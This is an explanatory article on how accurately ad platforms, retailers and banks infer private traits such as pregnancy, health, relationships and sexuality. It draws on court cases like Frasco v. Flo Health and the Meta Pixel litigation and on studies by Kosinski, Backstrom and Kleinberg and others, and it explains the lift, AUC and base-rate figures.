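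Facebook didn't answer repeated questions about which data it used. The Intercept had linked the service to FBLearner Flow, Facebook's internal machine-learning software. Facebook said it was a "mischaracterization" that this software was used for marketing, and added that it had already said publicly that it used machine learning for ads. Its reply doesn't settle whether it could make the forecasts.

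The Intercept reports no accuracy figures from the document, and a customer can be "at risk" of leaving without being likely to leave. Suppose 5% of a carmaker's customers switch brands in a given year, but 10% of those on Facebook's list do. People on the list are twice as likely to switch as customers overall (a lift of 2), so the list could be worth buying even though 90% of them stay. Once the carmaker shows them ads, nobody can check the forecast just by waiting to see who leaves, because a customer who stays may have been persuaded by the ads or may never have considered leaving. To test the forecast, Facebook would have to withhold the ads from a random sample of the list and see how many left.

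Frank Pasquale, a law professor, told The Intercept that such predictions could become self-fulfilling, because Facebook would have "a financial interest in making it true". The advertiser that buys the list seems to have the opposite incentive, because it is paying to prevent the predicted outcome, though a competitor with the same list would want the prediction to come true.

### Life events in Amazon orders

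*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) provides the kind of figures that are missing for Target and Facebook. The researchers tested what could be inferred from a user embedding. They work at Amazon, but they built the embedding from a public data set of 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 Americans, who had also answered a survey about recent events in their lives.

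They counted each person's purchases in 1,864 product categories over six-month periods and compressed the counts into 128 numbers. A second model, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed those numbers as a mixture of a few patterns from a set of 512. A language model then compared people who showed a pattern strongly with people who didn't, and gave the pattern a name, such as "Premium Dog Food Buyers". A user could then ask for an audience in plain English. A language model chose the relevant patterns, and the system ranked everyone by how strongly they showed those patterns.

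To score each ranking, Kozaczuk and colleagues took as many people from the top as there were true cases and calculated the lift.

| Audience | Base rate | Purchases used | Average lift | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later buyers in six product categories | 8% to 54% | Before 2021 | 1.9 | 0.705 |
| People who became parents or moved house in 2021 | 5.2% and 21.5% | 2021 onwards | 5.3 | 0.715 |

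The product category results are true forecasts. The system used orders placed before 2021 to pick out people who would later buy pet, coffee, gardening, board game, music or baby products, and it did about twice as well as chance, a lift of about 2. Lift cannot exceed one divided by the share of people who buy, so a perfect ranking could have averaged at most about 4.5 across these six categories. For pet products, which more than half of the people bought, the limit is 1.9.

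The life-event result has a higher lift but is not a forecast, because the system used orders from the year of the event and afterwards, when many new parents were already buying nappies. Even so, unless the system did worse than chance on movers, at least half of the 226 people it ranked as likeliest to be new parents were not. The lifts for movers and new parents averaged 5.3. Because 21.5% of people moved house, the lift for movers can't have been above 4.65, so the lift for new parents must have been at least 5.95. If the system did no better than chance on movers, the lift for new parents was 9.6. Multiplying these two lifts by the base rate of 5.2% gives a precision between about 31% and 50%.

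One reason may be that many people buy baby products without having a new baby. About 21% of the people in the study later bought some, roughly four times the share who became parents in 2021. The buyers probably include parents of toddlers, grandparents and friends buying presents.

Kozaczuk and colleagues left out other events in the survey, such as divorces and job changes, because either too few people reported them or the events "did not correlate with category-level behavior changes". These omissions raise the average lift, because a life event that doesn't change a person's shopping would have had a lift near 1. In another test, the researchers used embeddings built from people's film ratings to predict their age group, gender and occupation, and got an average AUC of only 0.58 to 0.60.

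The method does make such searches easier. Finding new parents in an embedding used to require a list of known new parents to learn from, such as the baby registry Pole had, but this system needed only a description. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that anyone with the embeddings and some example histories could look for sensitive traits in the same way. They add that a company could also use the named patterns to find and remove such traits.

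### A bank that labels payments

A major Japanese bank searches for customers by description. Its staff used to read individual customers' transactions and write short notes about them. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) reports that an AI system now does this for tens of millions of people.

Running a language model on every customer's history would be expensive, so the system groups payments by the other party and by whether the customer paid or received money. It asks the model once what each of about 50,000 common combinations suggests about a customer. Paying a music school suggests a pupil or a parent, while being paid by one suggests a teacher. For payments to a firm that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly, the model's leading description was a busy parent in a two-income household, with a strength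 of about 0.45 out of 1. The system attaches that description to everyone who has made such a payment. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that this costs about 1/300 as much as asking about each customer separately.

The bank records customers' payments and infers descriptions of the customers from them. These inferences can be wrong, since a customer who paid a wedding venue could be the bride's father. The descriptions can also rest on very little evidence, because customers average only about five transactions in six months. Mitsuhashi and colleagues calculate that over 99.9% of customers have at least one payment that the system has labelled, so almost all of them have a profile, but this figure doesn't measure how many profiles are right.

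They tested accuracy on the Amazon data set that Kozaczuk and colleagues used, not on the bank's customers. A language model estimated how likely each event was, once from a person's list of purchases and once from the labels the system had derived from those purchases.

| Event in 2021 | People reporting it | AUC from purchases | AUC from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant | 145 | 0.816 | 0.780 |
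| Had a child | 159 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Moved house | 1,085 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| Lost a job | 594 | 0.501 | 0.517 |
| Divorced | 63 | 0.492 | 0.565 |

Pregnancy and childbirth can be predicted clearly better than chance, but predictions of the other events are close to guessing. For job loss and divorce, the purchase lists did no better than the labels, so the labels don't explain the failure. Amazon orders may contain few signs of these events, or the language model may have missed them. The results agree with those of Kozaczuk and colleagues, but this is limited confirmation because both studies rely on the same few thousand volunteers.

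The pregnancy scores are again based on hindsight. The orders run from 2018 to 2022 and the system ignores their dates, so a pram bought after the birth could help identify a pregnancy in 2021. The strengths the model attached to its descriptions didn't help much here either. They were not significantly higher for people who had become pregnant than for people who hadn't, although that comparison included only 34 pregnancies.

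Mitsuhashi and colleagues also report precision for house moves. 26% of the people the system labelled as movers had moved. About 21.5% of people in this data set moved in 2021, so the lift was only 1.2. The system found 32% of the movers. When the language model was given the purchase lists instead, its precision rose to 34%, but it found only 8% of the movers.

Bank records could well be more revealing than Amazon orders. A salary that stops arriving is a more direct sign of a lost job than anything in a shopping basket, and a first payment to a new landlord is good evidence of a move. Mitsuhashi and colleagues publish no test of this. Their only published result from the bank itself is a map of its labels, coloured by how often customers with each label clicked on the bank's marketing, with the values altered to protect commercial secrets.

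## How much do they know about people's health?

Ad platforms hold health information about many people, mainly because other companies' apps and websites have sent it to them. Two lawsuits in California have produced detailed evidence of how this happens. There is much less evidence that a platform can infer an illness nobody has reported to it, and most of that evidence comes from researchers' experiments.

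### What a period tracker sent to Meta

Flo is an app that tracks periods, ovulation and pregnancies. In *Frasco v. Flo Health*, women who used the app between November 2016 and February 2019 sued Flo, Google, Meta and an analytics company called Flurry. The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the trial evidence on how data from the app travelled.

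New users of the Flo app had to complete a survey before they could use it. Each time a woman tapped "Next", the app passed the name of the question and a value for her answer to the Facebook SDK, Meta code that Flo had built into the app. The SDK sent both to Meta with identifiers for her device, whether or not she had a Facebook account. Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for the plaintiffs, captured this traffic by running old versions of the app.

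| What the woman entered | What Meta received |
|---|---|
| Whether she wanted to get pregnant, track her cycle or track a pregnancy | Her choice |
| The day her last period started | "Known" or "unknown" |
| The usual length of her period and cycle | "Known" or "unknown" |
| Her year of birth | Her age and an age range |
| Nothing further (Flo calculated the result) | A day of her cycle, such as 16, and a type of day, such as "pregnancy" or "after fertility window" |

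Flo replaced the date of the last period with "known", but the cycle day could still reveal it. Trackers count from the first day of a period, so a woman on day 16 started her period 15 days earlier. Flo estimated when she was fertile, which took some inference, and Meta received the estimate by linkage.

The answer "I want to get pregnant" is especially useful for forecasting because Flo's users gave it before conceiving, whereas Target's statistician had to wait for a pregnancy to change what a woman bought. Some answers may have been false, and the defendants raised the problem of "fakes", but the court held that Flo's own data could identify them.

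On August 1, 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1960s wiretapping law that prohibits eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications without consent. Meta said it believed the claims were false, and it planned to appeal, according to *Tracking Periods and Consumer Data*. In September, Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict. He dismissed as speculation Meta's suggestion that some of the data might have shown only that a woman used the app.

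The jury didn't have to decide what Meta did with the answers, because a violation of this law occurs at the moment of recording. Egelman testified that Meta wanted the data for advertising. The verdict doesn't establish that Meta labelled anyone as pregnant, or that any woman saw different ads because of what she told Flo.

The other defendants settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* (2026), a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) reports that Google's share was $48 million and Flo's was $8 million, which leaves $3.5 million for Flurry. The total is about $5 for each of the roughly 12 million class members before lawyers' fees, but only those who file a claim get anything. In October 2026 Donato said he would give the settlements final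 approval and cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

Meta could owe far more. The act sets damages at $5,000 per violation, regardless of how much Meta learned from a recording, and the plaintiffs have proposed that sum for each member of the California class, according to Courthouse News. Their lawyer told Donato that there might be 1.6 million claimants, for a total of $8 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users*, 2025). The number was still in dispute in December 2025, when Donato signalled that he would press both sides to identify as many class members as possible (Swift, *Google, Flo privacy settlement 'seems fine'*, 2025). Labaton Keller Sucharow's page listed no award against Meta in June 2026.

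### What hospital websites sent

The second case, *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*, concerns the tracking pixels that hospitals and clinics put on their websites. The plaintiffs' motion, which Cohen Milstein and other law firms filed in September 2025, lists some of what Meta's records contain about one person's visits to the website of MedStar Health, a hospital group:

- a click on "Log In" on the page for the patient portal
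- a click on "Request an Appointment" on a page about emergency care for heart palpitations
- the page of a named doctor
- a search for "diabetes"
- the pages on the group's services for diabetes and for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease

By default, the plaintiffs say, the pixel reported full page addresses and the text of the buttons visitors clicked, so a hospital didn't have to choose to send these details. One of their experts found these automatic reports on every healthcare site he examined from before the suit began in June 2022. On one of those sites, the source code showed that the setting was off.

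Meta's software then matched each report to a Facebook user, as described earlier, and sorted it into categories. Another of the plaintiffs' experts, who examined Meta's systems, found health categories as specific as "skin cancer". According to the motion, the software converted the sorted reports into "features", the industry's word for a model's inputs. Those features are blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

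IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026) reports Meta's defence that healthcare providers control how they install and configure the pixel. Meta's terms forbid websites from sending it health information. Meta also has a filter for data that arrives anyway, which it says is designed to keep any potentially sensitive health data it detects out of "our ads ranking and optimization systems".

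The plaintiffs call that claim false. They allege that the filter had an exception and was never designed to block most of the data in the case. The details are redacted, so an outsider can't judge how much got through. Sworn testimony shows that Meta considered stronger measures in February 2019, when its executives discussed three options. Graham Mudd, a former vice president, testified that staff recommended the most conservative option and that he would choose it today. Meta instead chose to detect and drop terms on a blocklist.

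Such a list might catch the word "diabetes" in a page address, but it would miss a click on "Log In" at a patient portal, which strongly suggests that the person is a patient of that hospital even though it includes no disease name.

In July 2024 Meta began shortening the web addresses it receives from health websites, so that a page about cancer treatment appears only as the hospital's name. The plaintiffs say that Meta still collects the full address in hashed form, and that their expert reversed the hashes using public data. A hospital's pages are public, so anyone can hash the pages' addresses and look for a match, much as Meta does with e-mail addresses.

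Some of the best evidence no longer exists. The court found that Meta "knew or consciously disregarded that there was key data" in two tables it failed to preserve. The tables showed which healthcare sites used the pixel and where people clicked. The plaintiffs say that during the case Meta also retired an internal system that had sorted the reports into health categories.

In December 2022 the judge, William Orrick, declined to order Meta to stop the collection while the case continued, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2022). On October 30, 2026, he certified four classes of Facebook users, which lets the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in them. Richards (2026), in *A class action lawsuit alleging the Meta pixel illegally collected patient data*, describes the classes, which cover the period since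 June 17, 2018:

| Class | What Meta allegedly received |
|---|---|
| Patient status | Clicks to enter a patient portal, book an appointment, pay a bill or take a diagnostic quiz |
| Health information | Communications identifying a doctor, condition or treatment |
| Prescription drugs | Communications with a drug's website, from people with a prescription for it |
| Device intrusion | No particular information (Meta placed a cookie or ran code on the person's device) |

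Orrick certified the class, rejecting Meta's arguments on the main dispute, which was whether questions common to all class members outweigh their individual differences, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. In March 2026 another judge in the same district had refused to certify a class in a suit about pixels on tax-filing websites, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), Meta's law firm in that case. Neither ruling decides whether the allegations are true or what Meta knew about anyone.

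### From a page visit to a diagnosis

Both cases are mainly about linkage. A woman told Flo she was pregnant, or a man clicked a button on his hospital's website, and Meta received a record of it. The evidence suggests that Meta held far more health information than its users realised, but includes no test of whether Meta could identify an illness without such a record.

A visit to a hospital's page about ulcerative colitis isn't a diagnosis, since relatives, students, and people with similar symptoms also read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.3% of people have the disease and 30% of the page's visitors do. If Meta's software treated every visitor as a patient, it would be wrong 70% of the time, even though visitors would be 100 times as likely as the average person to have the disease (a lift of 100).

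To belong to the plaintiffs' proposed prescription class, a person needs a prescription for the drug whose website they visited. The plaintiffs propose to find class members by combining Meta's records with declarations from the people themselves, so here too, Meta's records alone may not show who takes the drug.

It is also unclear whether a category like "skin cancer" describes only the page or also the visitor. If it describes only the page, Meta's software can assign it with a list of keywords. If it becomes a lasting input to the model's predictions about the visitor, it works as a health inference, whatever Meta calls it. The plaintiffs allege that Meta makes "health information inferences" about patients and uses them to help other advertisers, but the public version of their motion gives no figure for how often those inferences are right.

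### Illness in search logs

In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) used logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to test whether online behaviour reveals an illness before anyone records it. Pancreatic cancer is a good test case because doctors usually find it late, after months of vague symptoms such as weight loss, itching or back pain.

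The researchers first looked for people whose searches implied a recent diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, such as someone who typed that they had been told they had it. They then used these people's earlier searches to train a model to distinguish them from other searchers. The model identified 5% to 15% of the cases while wrongly flagging between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the other searchers.

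These false-alarm rates are extremely low, but so is the base rate. About 16 in 100,000 Americans receive this diagnosis in a year. If the study's rates held among a million searchers, 160 of whom were about to be diagnosed, and if the higher recall came with the higher false-alarm rate, the results would be:

| Cut-off | Cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 160 | 10 | 44% |
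| Loose | 24 of 160 | 100 | 19% |

That would be impressive for a disease this rare, since even the loose cut-off has a lift of about 1,200. A hospital could offer scans to 124 people at reasonable cost. But the model would miss at least 85% of the patients, so a company that relied on its flags to tell who had cancer would usually be wrong about the people who did.

The study's main weakness is that Paparrizos and colleagues had no medical records to confirm who had the cancer. They counted people as cases if their searches sounded like a patient's, so the model predicted those searches rather than confirmed diagnoses. This method could count a daughter who searched on her father's behalf as a case, and a patient who never typed the diagnosis into Bing as healthy.

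### Illness in Facebook posts

Two later studies used medical records. For *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues recruited patients at an urban emergency department who agreed to share their records and Facebook posts. Of the 683 people in the analysis, 114 had a diagnosis of depression. For each patient with a diagnosis, the researchers selected five without one, to approximate how common depression is.

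"Facebook language predicts depression in medical records" describes a model that identified patients with depression from their Facebook posts. The model reached an AUC of 0.69 using only posts written before the first recorded diagnosis. It reached 0.72 using posts from the six months before diagnosis, for people who had written enough. Signs of depression included words about sadness, loneliness and hostility, and frequent use of "I" and "me".

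The standard assumption that the scores of people with and without depression follow bell curves of equal width gives a rough idea of how many false alarms this would mean. A cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of people without depression would find about 28% of those with it. About 8% of American adults have a major depressive episode in a given year, so among 1,000 adults the system would correctly flag 22 people and wrongly flag 92. About one flag in five would be right, a lift of roughly 2.5 over flagging people at random.

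Some of those apparent false alarms might be correct predictions, because the researchers counted people as free of depression if their records didn't mention it. Many depressed people never see a doctor about it. Emergency department patients also differ from Facebook users in general.

*Evaluating the Predictability of Medical Conditions from Social Media Posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) tested predictions of 21 groups of conditions among 999 consenting patients, whose Facebook posts totaled about 20 million words. Adding the posts to age, sex and race improved the predictions for 18 of the 21 groups. The posts helped most with diabetes and with mental health conditions such as anxiety, depression and psychosis.

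Comparing the model with one that uses only demographics is a demanding and sensible test, because a model that gave every older person a high diabetes score would do better than chance without learning anything from their posts. But an improvement over demographics can still be small. Some signs were also indirect. Religious words such as "God" and "pray" were associated with diabetes, although they don't describe a symptom. Such a link may not hold in a population where different people use those words.

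*Key Language Markers of Depression on Social Media Depend on Race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared matched groups of Black and white Americans. Greater use of "I" went with more severe depression among the white participants but not among the Black ones. Models that predicted severity did poorly on Black participants even when the researchers trained them only on posts by Black people. A single accuracy figure for a platform's whole population could therefore hide the fact that the system barely works for one group.

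Two developments in 2025 and 2026 have made health inference easier, though the studies described here didn't test an ad platform. First, sensor data has improved. The Apple models that detected pregnancies were trained on 2.5 billion hours of watch and phone data from 162,000 people, and Erturk and colleagues evaluated them on 57 health-related tasks. Second, a language model can look for a condition without the set of known cases that Paparrizos and Eichstaedt each had to assemble. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested this by having a model look for pregnancies in Amazon orders.

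### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook has openly run at least one system that predicts its users' health. In 2017 it began using software in the United States to find posts by people who might be about to harm themselves, and that November it announced it would expand this to other countries, but not to the European Union.

The software scores the words of a post and its replies, because a friend who asks "Are you OK?" may have noticed something the post leaves unclear. Facebook trained the first version on posts that users had reported. If the score is high enough, a human reviewer reads the post and decides whether to offer the person help or, in urgent cases, contact the emergency services. Facebook's engineers explained that searching for phrases wasn't enough, because people also joke that their homework makes them want to kill themselves.

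Detecting suicide plans that people announce in posts is a narrower task than detecting depression from ordinary posts, because the plan is already stated and the system mostly has to judge whether the person means it. The system can't identify people at risk who post nothing.

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. The figure shows that Facebook acted on its predictions, but it doesn't measure how many of the 3,500 were in danger or how many people in danger the system missed. Barnett and Torous (2019) criticised the company in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* for running what amounted to a public health programme without publishing evidence on either point.

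Suicide is hard to predict because it is rare. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide in a year. Among a million people, a system with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 112 of the 140 who will die and wrongly flag almost 10,000 others, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed published models and found that for most of them, 1% or fewer of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

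Facebook's precision may well be much higher, because its system looks for signs of an immediate crisis, often in the person's own words, and a reviewer checks the result. Measuring that precision against deaths would also be misleading, since a successful rescue would count as a false alarm. But mistakes here can do far more harm than showing a pram ad to the wrong person, because an unnecessary police visit can frighten or endanger the person it was meant to protect.

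### Google Flu Trends

Google tried an easier problem with Flu Trends, which it launched in 2008. The service estimated how much flu there was in a region without having to identify who was ill. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*, describe the method. They took 50 million common search queries and tested how closely the popularity of each one followed official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. They combined the best 45 into a single share of searches, *Q*, and related it to *I*, the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness:

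$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

The researchers fitted the two constants, β₀ and β₁, to past data. For weeks they left out of the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The estimates were available within about a day, while the CDC's figures took one to two weeks.

The model then missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, and Google revised it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu was more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from the CDC's slightly old data would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

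Part of the problem was how Google selected queries. It compared 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points, so many were bound to match by chance or because they were popular in winter. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, follow the flu season fairly well. Lazer and colleagues also note that Google began suggesting related searches, which changed what people looked up. News coverage can have a similar effect, because healthy people worried about flu search for it too.

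Flu Trends shows how Google's estimates of total shop visits for advertisers could go wrong. Errors about individuals cancel out in a total only if they fall in both directions. When millions of healthy people start searching for flu in the same week, their searches all push the estimate too high. Google found out because the CDC published an independent figure every week. Few other platform predictions are checked this way.

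### Teenagers' moods

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page document by two Facebook executives in Australia. According to the newspaper, the executives wrote that the company could tell when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless" by monitoring their posts, photos and interactions. The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, and Facebook had prepared it for one of Australia's largest banks.

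Facebook called the report misleading and said it didn't offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It described the document as an analysis by an Australian researcher, intended to help marketers understand how people express themselves on Facebook. It also said that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads.

Both accounts can be partly true. For example, a chart showing that young people express more anxiety early in the week requires software that sorts posts by mood, but it doesn't require a mood label on anyone's profile or an option for a bank to target anxious teenagers. An advertiser could still use the chart by running its ads on the days when anxiety was high. And an ad system that predicts clicks might learn on its own to show certain products to unhappy teenagers, just as it can exploit a divorce without having a category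 for divorce.

The dispute returned in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. She said the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and had shared this with advertisers, and that it could serve a beauty ad to a girl who had just deleted a selfie. Meta said her testimony was false. Facebook can detect a deleted selfie without any prediction, because the deletion happens on its own service. It would have to infer that the girl deleted it because she felt bad about her looks, and she may have had another reason, such as her eyes being shut in the photo.

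## How much do they know about relationships, sexuality and personality?

Facebook has long had profile fields for a user's relationship status, their partner's name and whether they are interested in men or women. When people fill these in, the platform doesn't need to predict them. Researchers have used the answers to test whether software could infer them from a user's friendships or Likes. These tests produced some of the most-quoted figures on what platforms know, but the figures are weaker evidence about people who left the fields blank.

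### Picking out a partner

Lars Backstrom of Facebook and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (2013). For 1.3 million users who had declared a partner, they hid the partner's identity and tried to find that person among the user's friends using only the pattern of friendships.

The obvious guess is the friend who shares the most mutual friends with the user. It is wrong three times out of four, because an office or a college year is full of people who all know one another. A partner tends to know a few people from each part of the user's life. *Dispersion* measures this, by counting how many pairs of a couple's mutual friends are unconnected to each other:

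$$\text{disp}(u,v)=\sum_{s,t} d(s,t)$$

Here *u* is the user, *v* is the friend, and *s* and *t* are any two of their mutual friends. *d* is 1 if *s* and *t* are not friends and have no friends in common within the user's network other than *u* and *v*. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose Anna's Facebook friends are six colleagues who are all friends with one another, three relatives who are all friends with one another, and her husband, Ben. Ben is friends with two of the colleagues and two of the relatives, so he and Anna have four mutual friends, who make six pairs. The two colleagues know each other, and so do the two relatives. The other four pairs each consist of a colleague and a relative who are connected only through Anna and Ben, so Ben's dispersion is 4.

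Priya, one of the colleagues Ben knows, shares six friends with Anna: Ben and the other five colleagues. Her dispersion is 0 because Ben is connected to the rest of the office through the other colleague he knows. Counting mutual friends would point to Priya as Anna's partner, while dispersion points to Ben.

The best version of the measure divides dispersion by the number of mutual friends, then repeats the calculation with more weight on mutual friends who themselves score highly. Backstrom and Kleinberg compared it with simpler signals and with a model that combined 120 of them:

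| Friend ranked first by | Partner, all users | Partner, if married | Partner, if "in a relationship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual friends | 25% | 32% | 13% |
| Dispersion (best version) | 51% | 61% | 34% |
| Photos together | 42% | 45% | 35% |
| Views of the friend's profile | 30% | 21% | 44% |
| All signals combined | 71% | 72% | 68% |

Everyone in the study had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would be right at most 2% of the time. Profile views work best for new relationships, and dispersion works better once a couple's friends have had time to mix.

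These results are for people already known to have a partner. Single people also have a friend who scores highest, often a brother or sister, so a high score doesn't show that someone is in a relationship. Backstrom and Kleinberg tested this separately on about 129,000 users, 40% of whom were single. Guessing that everyone had a partner was right 59.8% of the time, and using the network measures raised that only to 61.6%. Age, gender, country and time on Facebook predicted it better, at 67.9%, and adding the network measures raised that to 68.3%. If Facebook had named the top-ranked friend as the partner of everyone in such a group, even the combined model, which identified the partner for 71% of people who had one, would have been right for only about 42% of the group.

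The study also used the measure to forecast break-ups. Among relationships less than a year old, users whose partner the measure had failed to pick out were roughly 50% more likely to list themselves as single 60 days later. A miss is still a weak warning of a break-up, because the measure fails for about two thirds of unmarried partners. If *r* is the break-up rate among the couples it gets right, the average rate is 0.34*r* + 0.66 × 1.5*r*, or 1.33*r*, so the couples it gets wrong break up only about 1.13 times as often as the average couple. Break-ups became steadily rarer as a partner's score rose, so the score itself would make a better forecast than whether the measure picked out the partner.

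### The psychiatrist's patients

Facebook's "People You May Know" feature, which suggests new friends, has sometimes exposed ties that people kept private. In the best-known case, it recommended a psychiatrist's patients to one another, as Kashmir Hill reported in Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016). The patients included people with serious illnesses or suicidal tendencies.

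Lisa thought Facebook had detected that her patients visited the same place. Hill suspected that the link was Lisa's phone number, according to Sophos News (2016). Lisa had given Facebook the number at some point, and her patients probably had it in their phones. If two of them let Facebook copy their address books, it would find the same number in both and could treat that as a sign that they knew each other. Hill calls this "contact chaining".

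Nobody has confirmed that this is what happened. Facebook would neither confirm nor deny it to Fortune (2016), and patient confidentiality kept both Hill and the company from investigating. By 2017 Hill was presenting contact chaining as the explanation, in a passage that Psychotherapy Notes' *How Facebook knows you’re a therapist* quotes. The evidence for contact chaining in general is better than the evidence for it in this case. According to Boing Boing (2017), Facebook told Hill that users could prevent suggestions based on a stranger's uploaded address book by changing who could look them up by phone number, which implies that an address book could otherwise produce a suggestion. When Hill gave the company a list of uncanny suggestions, a spokesperson picked out a lawyer's story as the likeliest to involve address books and offered more ordinary explanations for others, such as living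 in the same city (Slashdot's *How Facebook Figures Out Everyone You've Ever Met*).

If Hill is right, Facebook matched a phone number to two address books (linkage) and then inferred that their owners might know each other. That inference was probably wrong, since patients of the same psychiatrist are usually strangers. Facebook didn't need to know that Lisa was a psychiatrist for the suggestion to be revealing, because a patient who recognised a face from the waiting room could work out the connection.

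*Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information* (Hill, 2018) describes a later experiment in which Hill bought an ad aimed at the office landline number of Alan Mislove, a computer scientist who studies privacy on social networks. Mislove had never given Facebook that number, and Facebook had told Hill that such targeting wouldn't work, but Mislove saw the ad within hours. Someone else's address book is the most likely source of the number, though the ad's arrival doesn't prove it.

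### What Likes reveal

The most famous study of what platforms could infer, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 Americans recruited through a personality-quiz app called myPersonality. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things a person could like, then compressed each row into 100 numbers, or 30 for traits with less data. They trained a simple statistical model to predict each trait from those numbers and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

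| Trait | Source of the true answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | Researchers' view of profile pictures | 0.95 |
| Male or female | Facebook profile | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | "Interested in" field | 0.88 |
| Gay or straight, women | "Interested in" field | 0.75 |
| Parents separated before the person was 21 | Survey | 0.60 |

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model predicted sexuality mostly from weakly informative likes of popular things, such as Britney Spears.

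A University of Cambridge press release called the model "88% accurate" for male sexuality, and Science News reported that it had correctly identified gay men 88% of the time. Both make the same mistake as the headlines about Apple's pregnancy model. An AUC of 0.88 means that, given a random pair of one gay and one straight man, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. A model used outside the study would not be given such pairs, and only 4.3% of the men in the study were labeled "gay".

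The bell-curve assumption used above for depression gives an idea of what would happen with 10,000 men, 430 of them gay:

| Share of straight men wrongly labelled | Gay men found | Straight men labelled gay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | 96 | 53% |
| 10% | 279 | 957 | 23% |
| 20% | 343 | 1,943 | 15% |

The last row shows the cut-off at which the model is equally accurate for gay and straight men. It classifies about 80% of each group correctly, but 85% of the men it labels gay are straight. The AUC and base rate were both lower for women. At a cut-off that wrongly labelled 10% of straight women as gay, about one in 12 of the women labelled gay would actually be gay.

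The middle row's lift of about 5 would satisfy an advertiser, but a government that used the same list to punish homosexuality would mostly punish straight men. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life "even if incorrect".

The labels came from people willing to tell Facebook whom they were interested in. A gay man who had entered "women" counted as straight, so some of the predictions scored as errors may have been correct. But a man who hides his sexuality may also be careful about what he likes on Facebook, and the study can't show how accurately the model would classify him.

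Parents' separation is in one way a fairer test, because Facebook has no field for it and the researchers had to ask people directly. Of the 766 people surveyed, 44% had parents who had separated. The predictions had an AUC of 0.60, not far from the 0.50 expected from guessing. The university's release described this as 60% accuracy, "worthwhile for advertisers", but someone who assumed that everyone's parents had stayed together would have been right 56% of the time.

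Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of people whose parents stayed together would find only 18% of those whose parents separated. This weaker model would still have a precision of 58%, compared with 23% for gay men at the same false-alarm rate, because separated parents are ten times as common in this group as gay men are among the men. Its lift is only 1.3, so the Likes contributed very little.

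### Does a computer know you better than your spouse?

The belief that platforms know people better than their families do comes largely from a follow-up study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). Its 86,220 volunteers had answered a 100-question test of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model predicted their scores from their Likes, while friends and relatives rated them on a 10-question form. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, too few for the model to be more accurate than a spouse.

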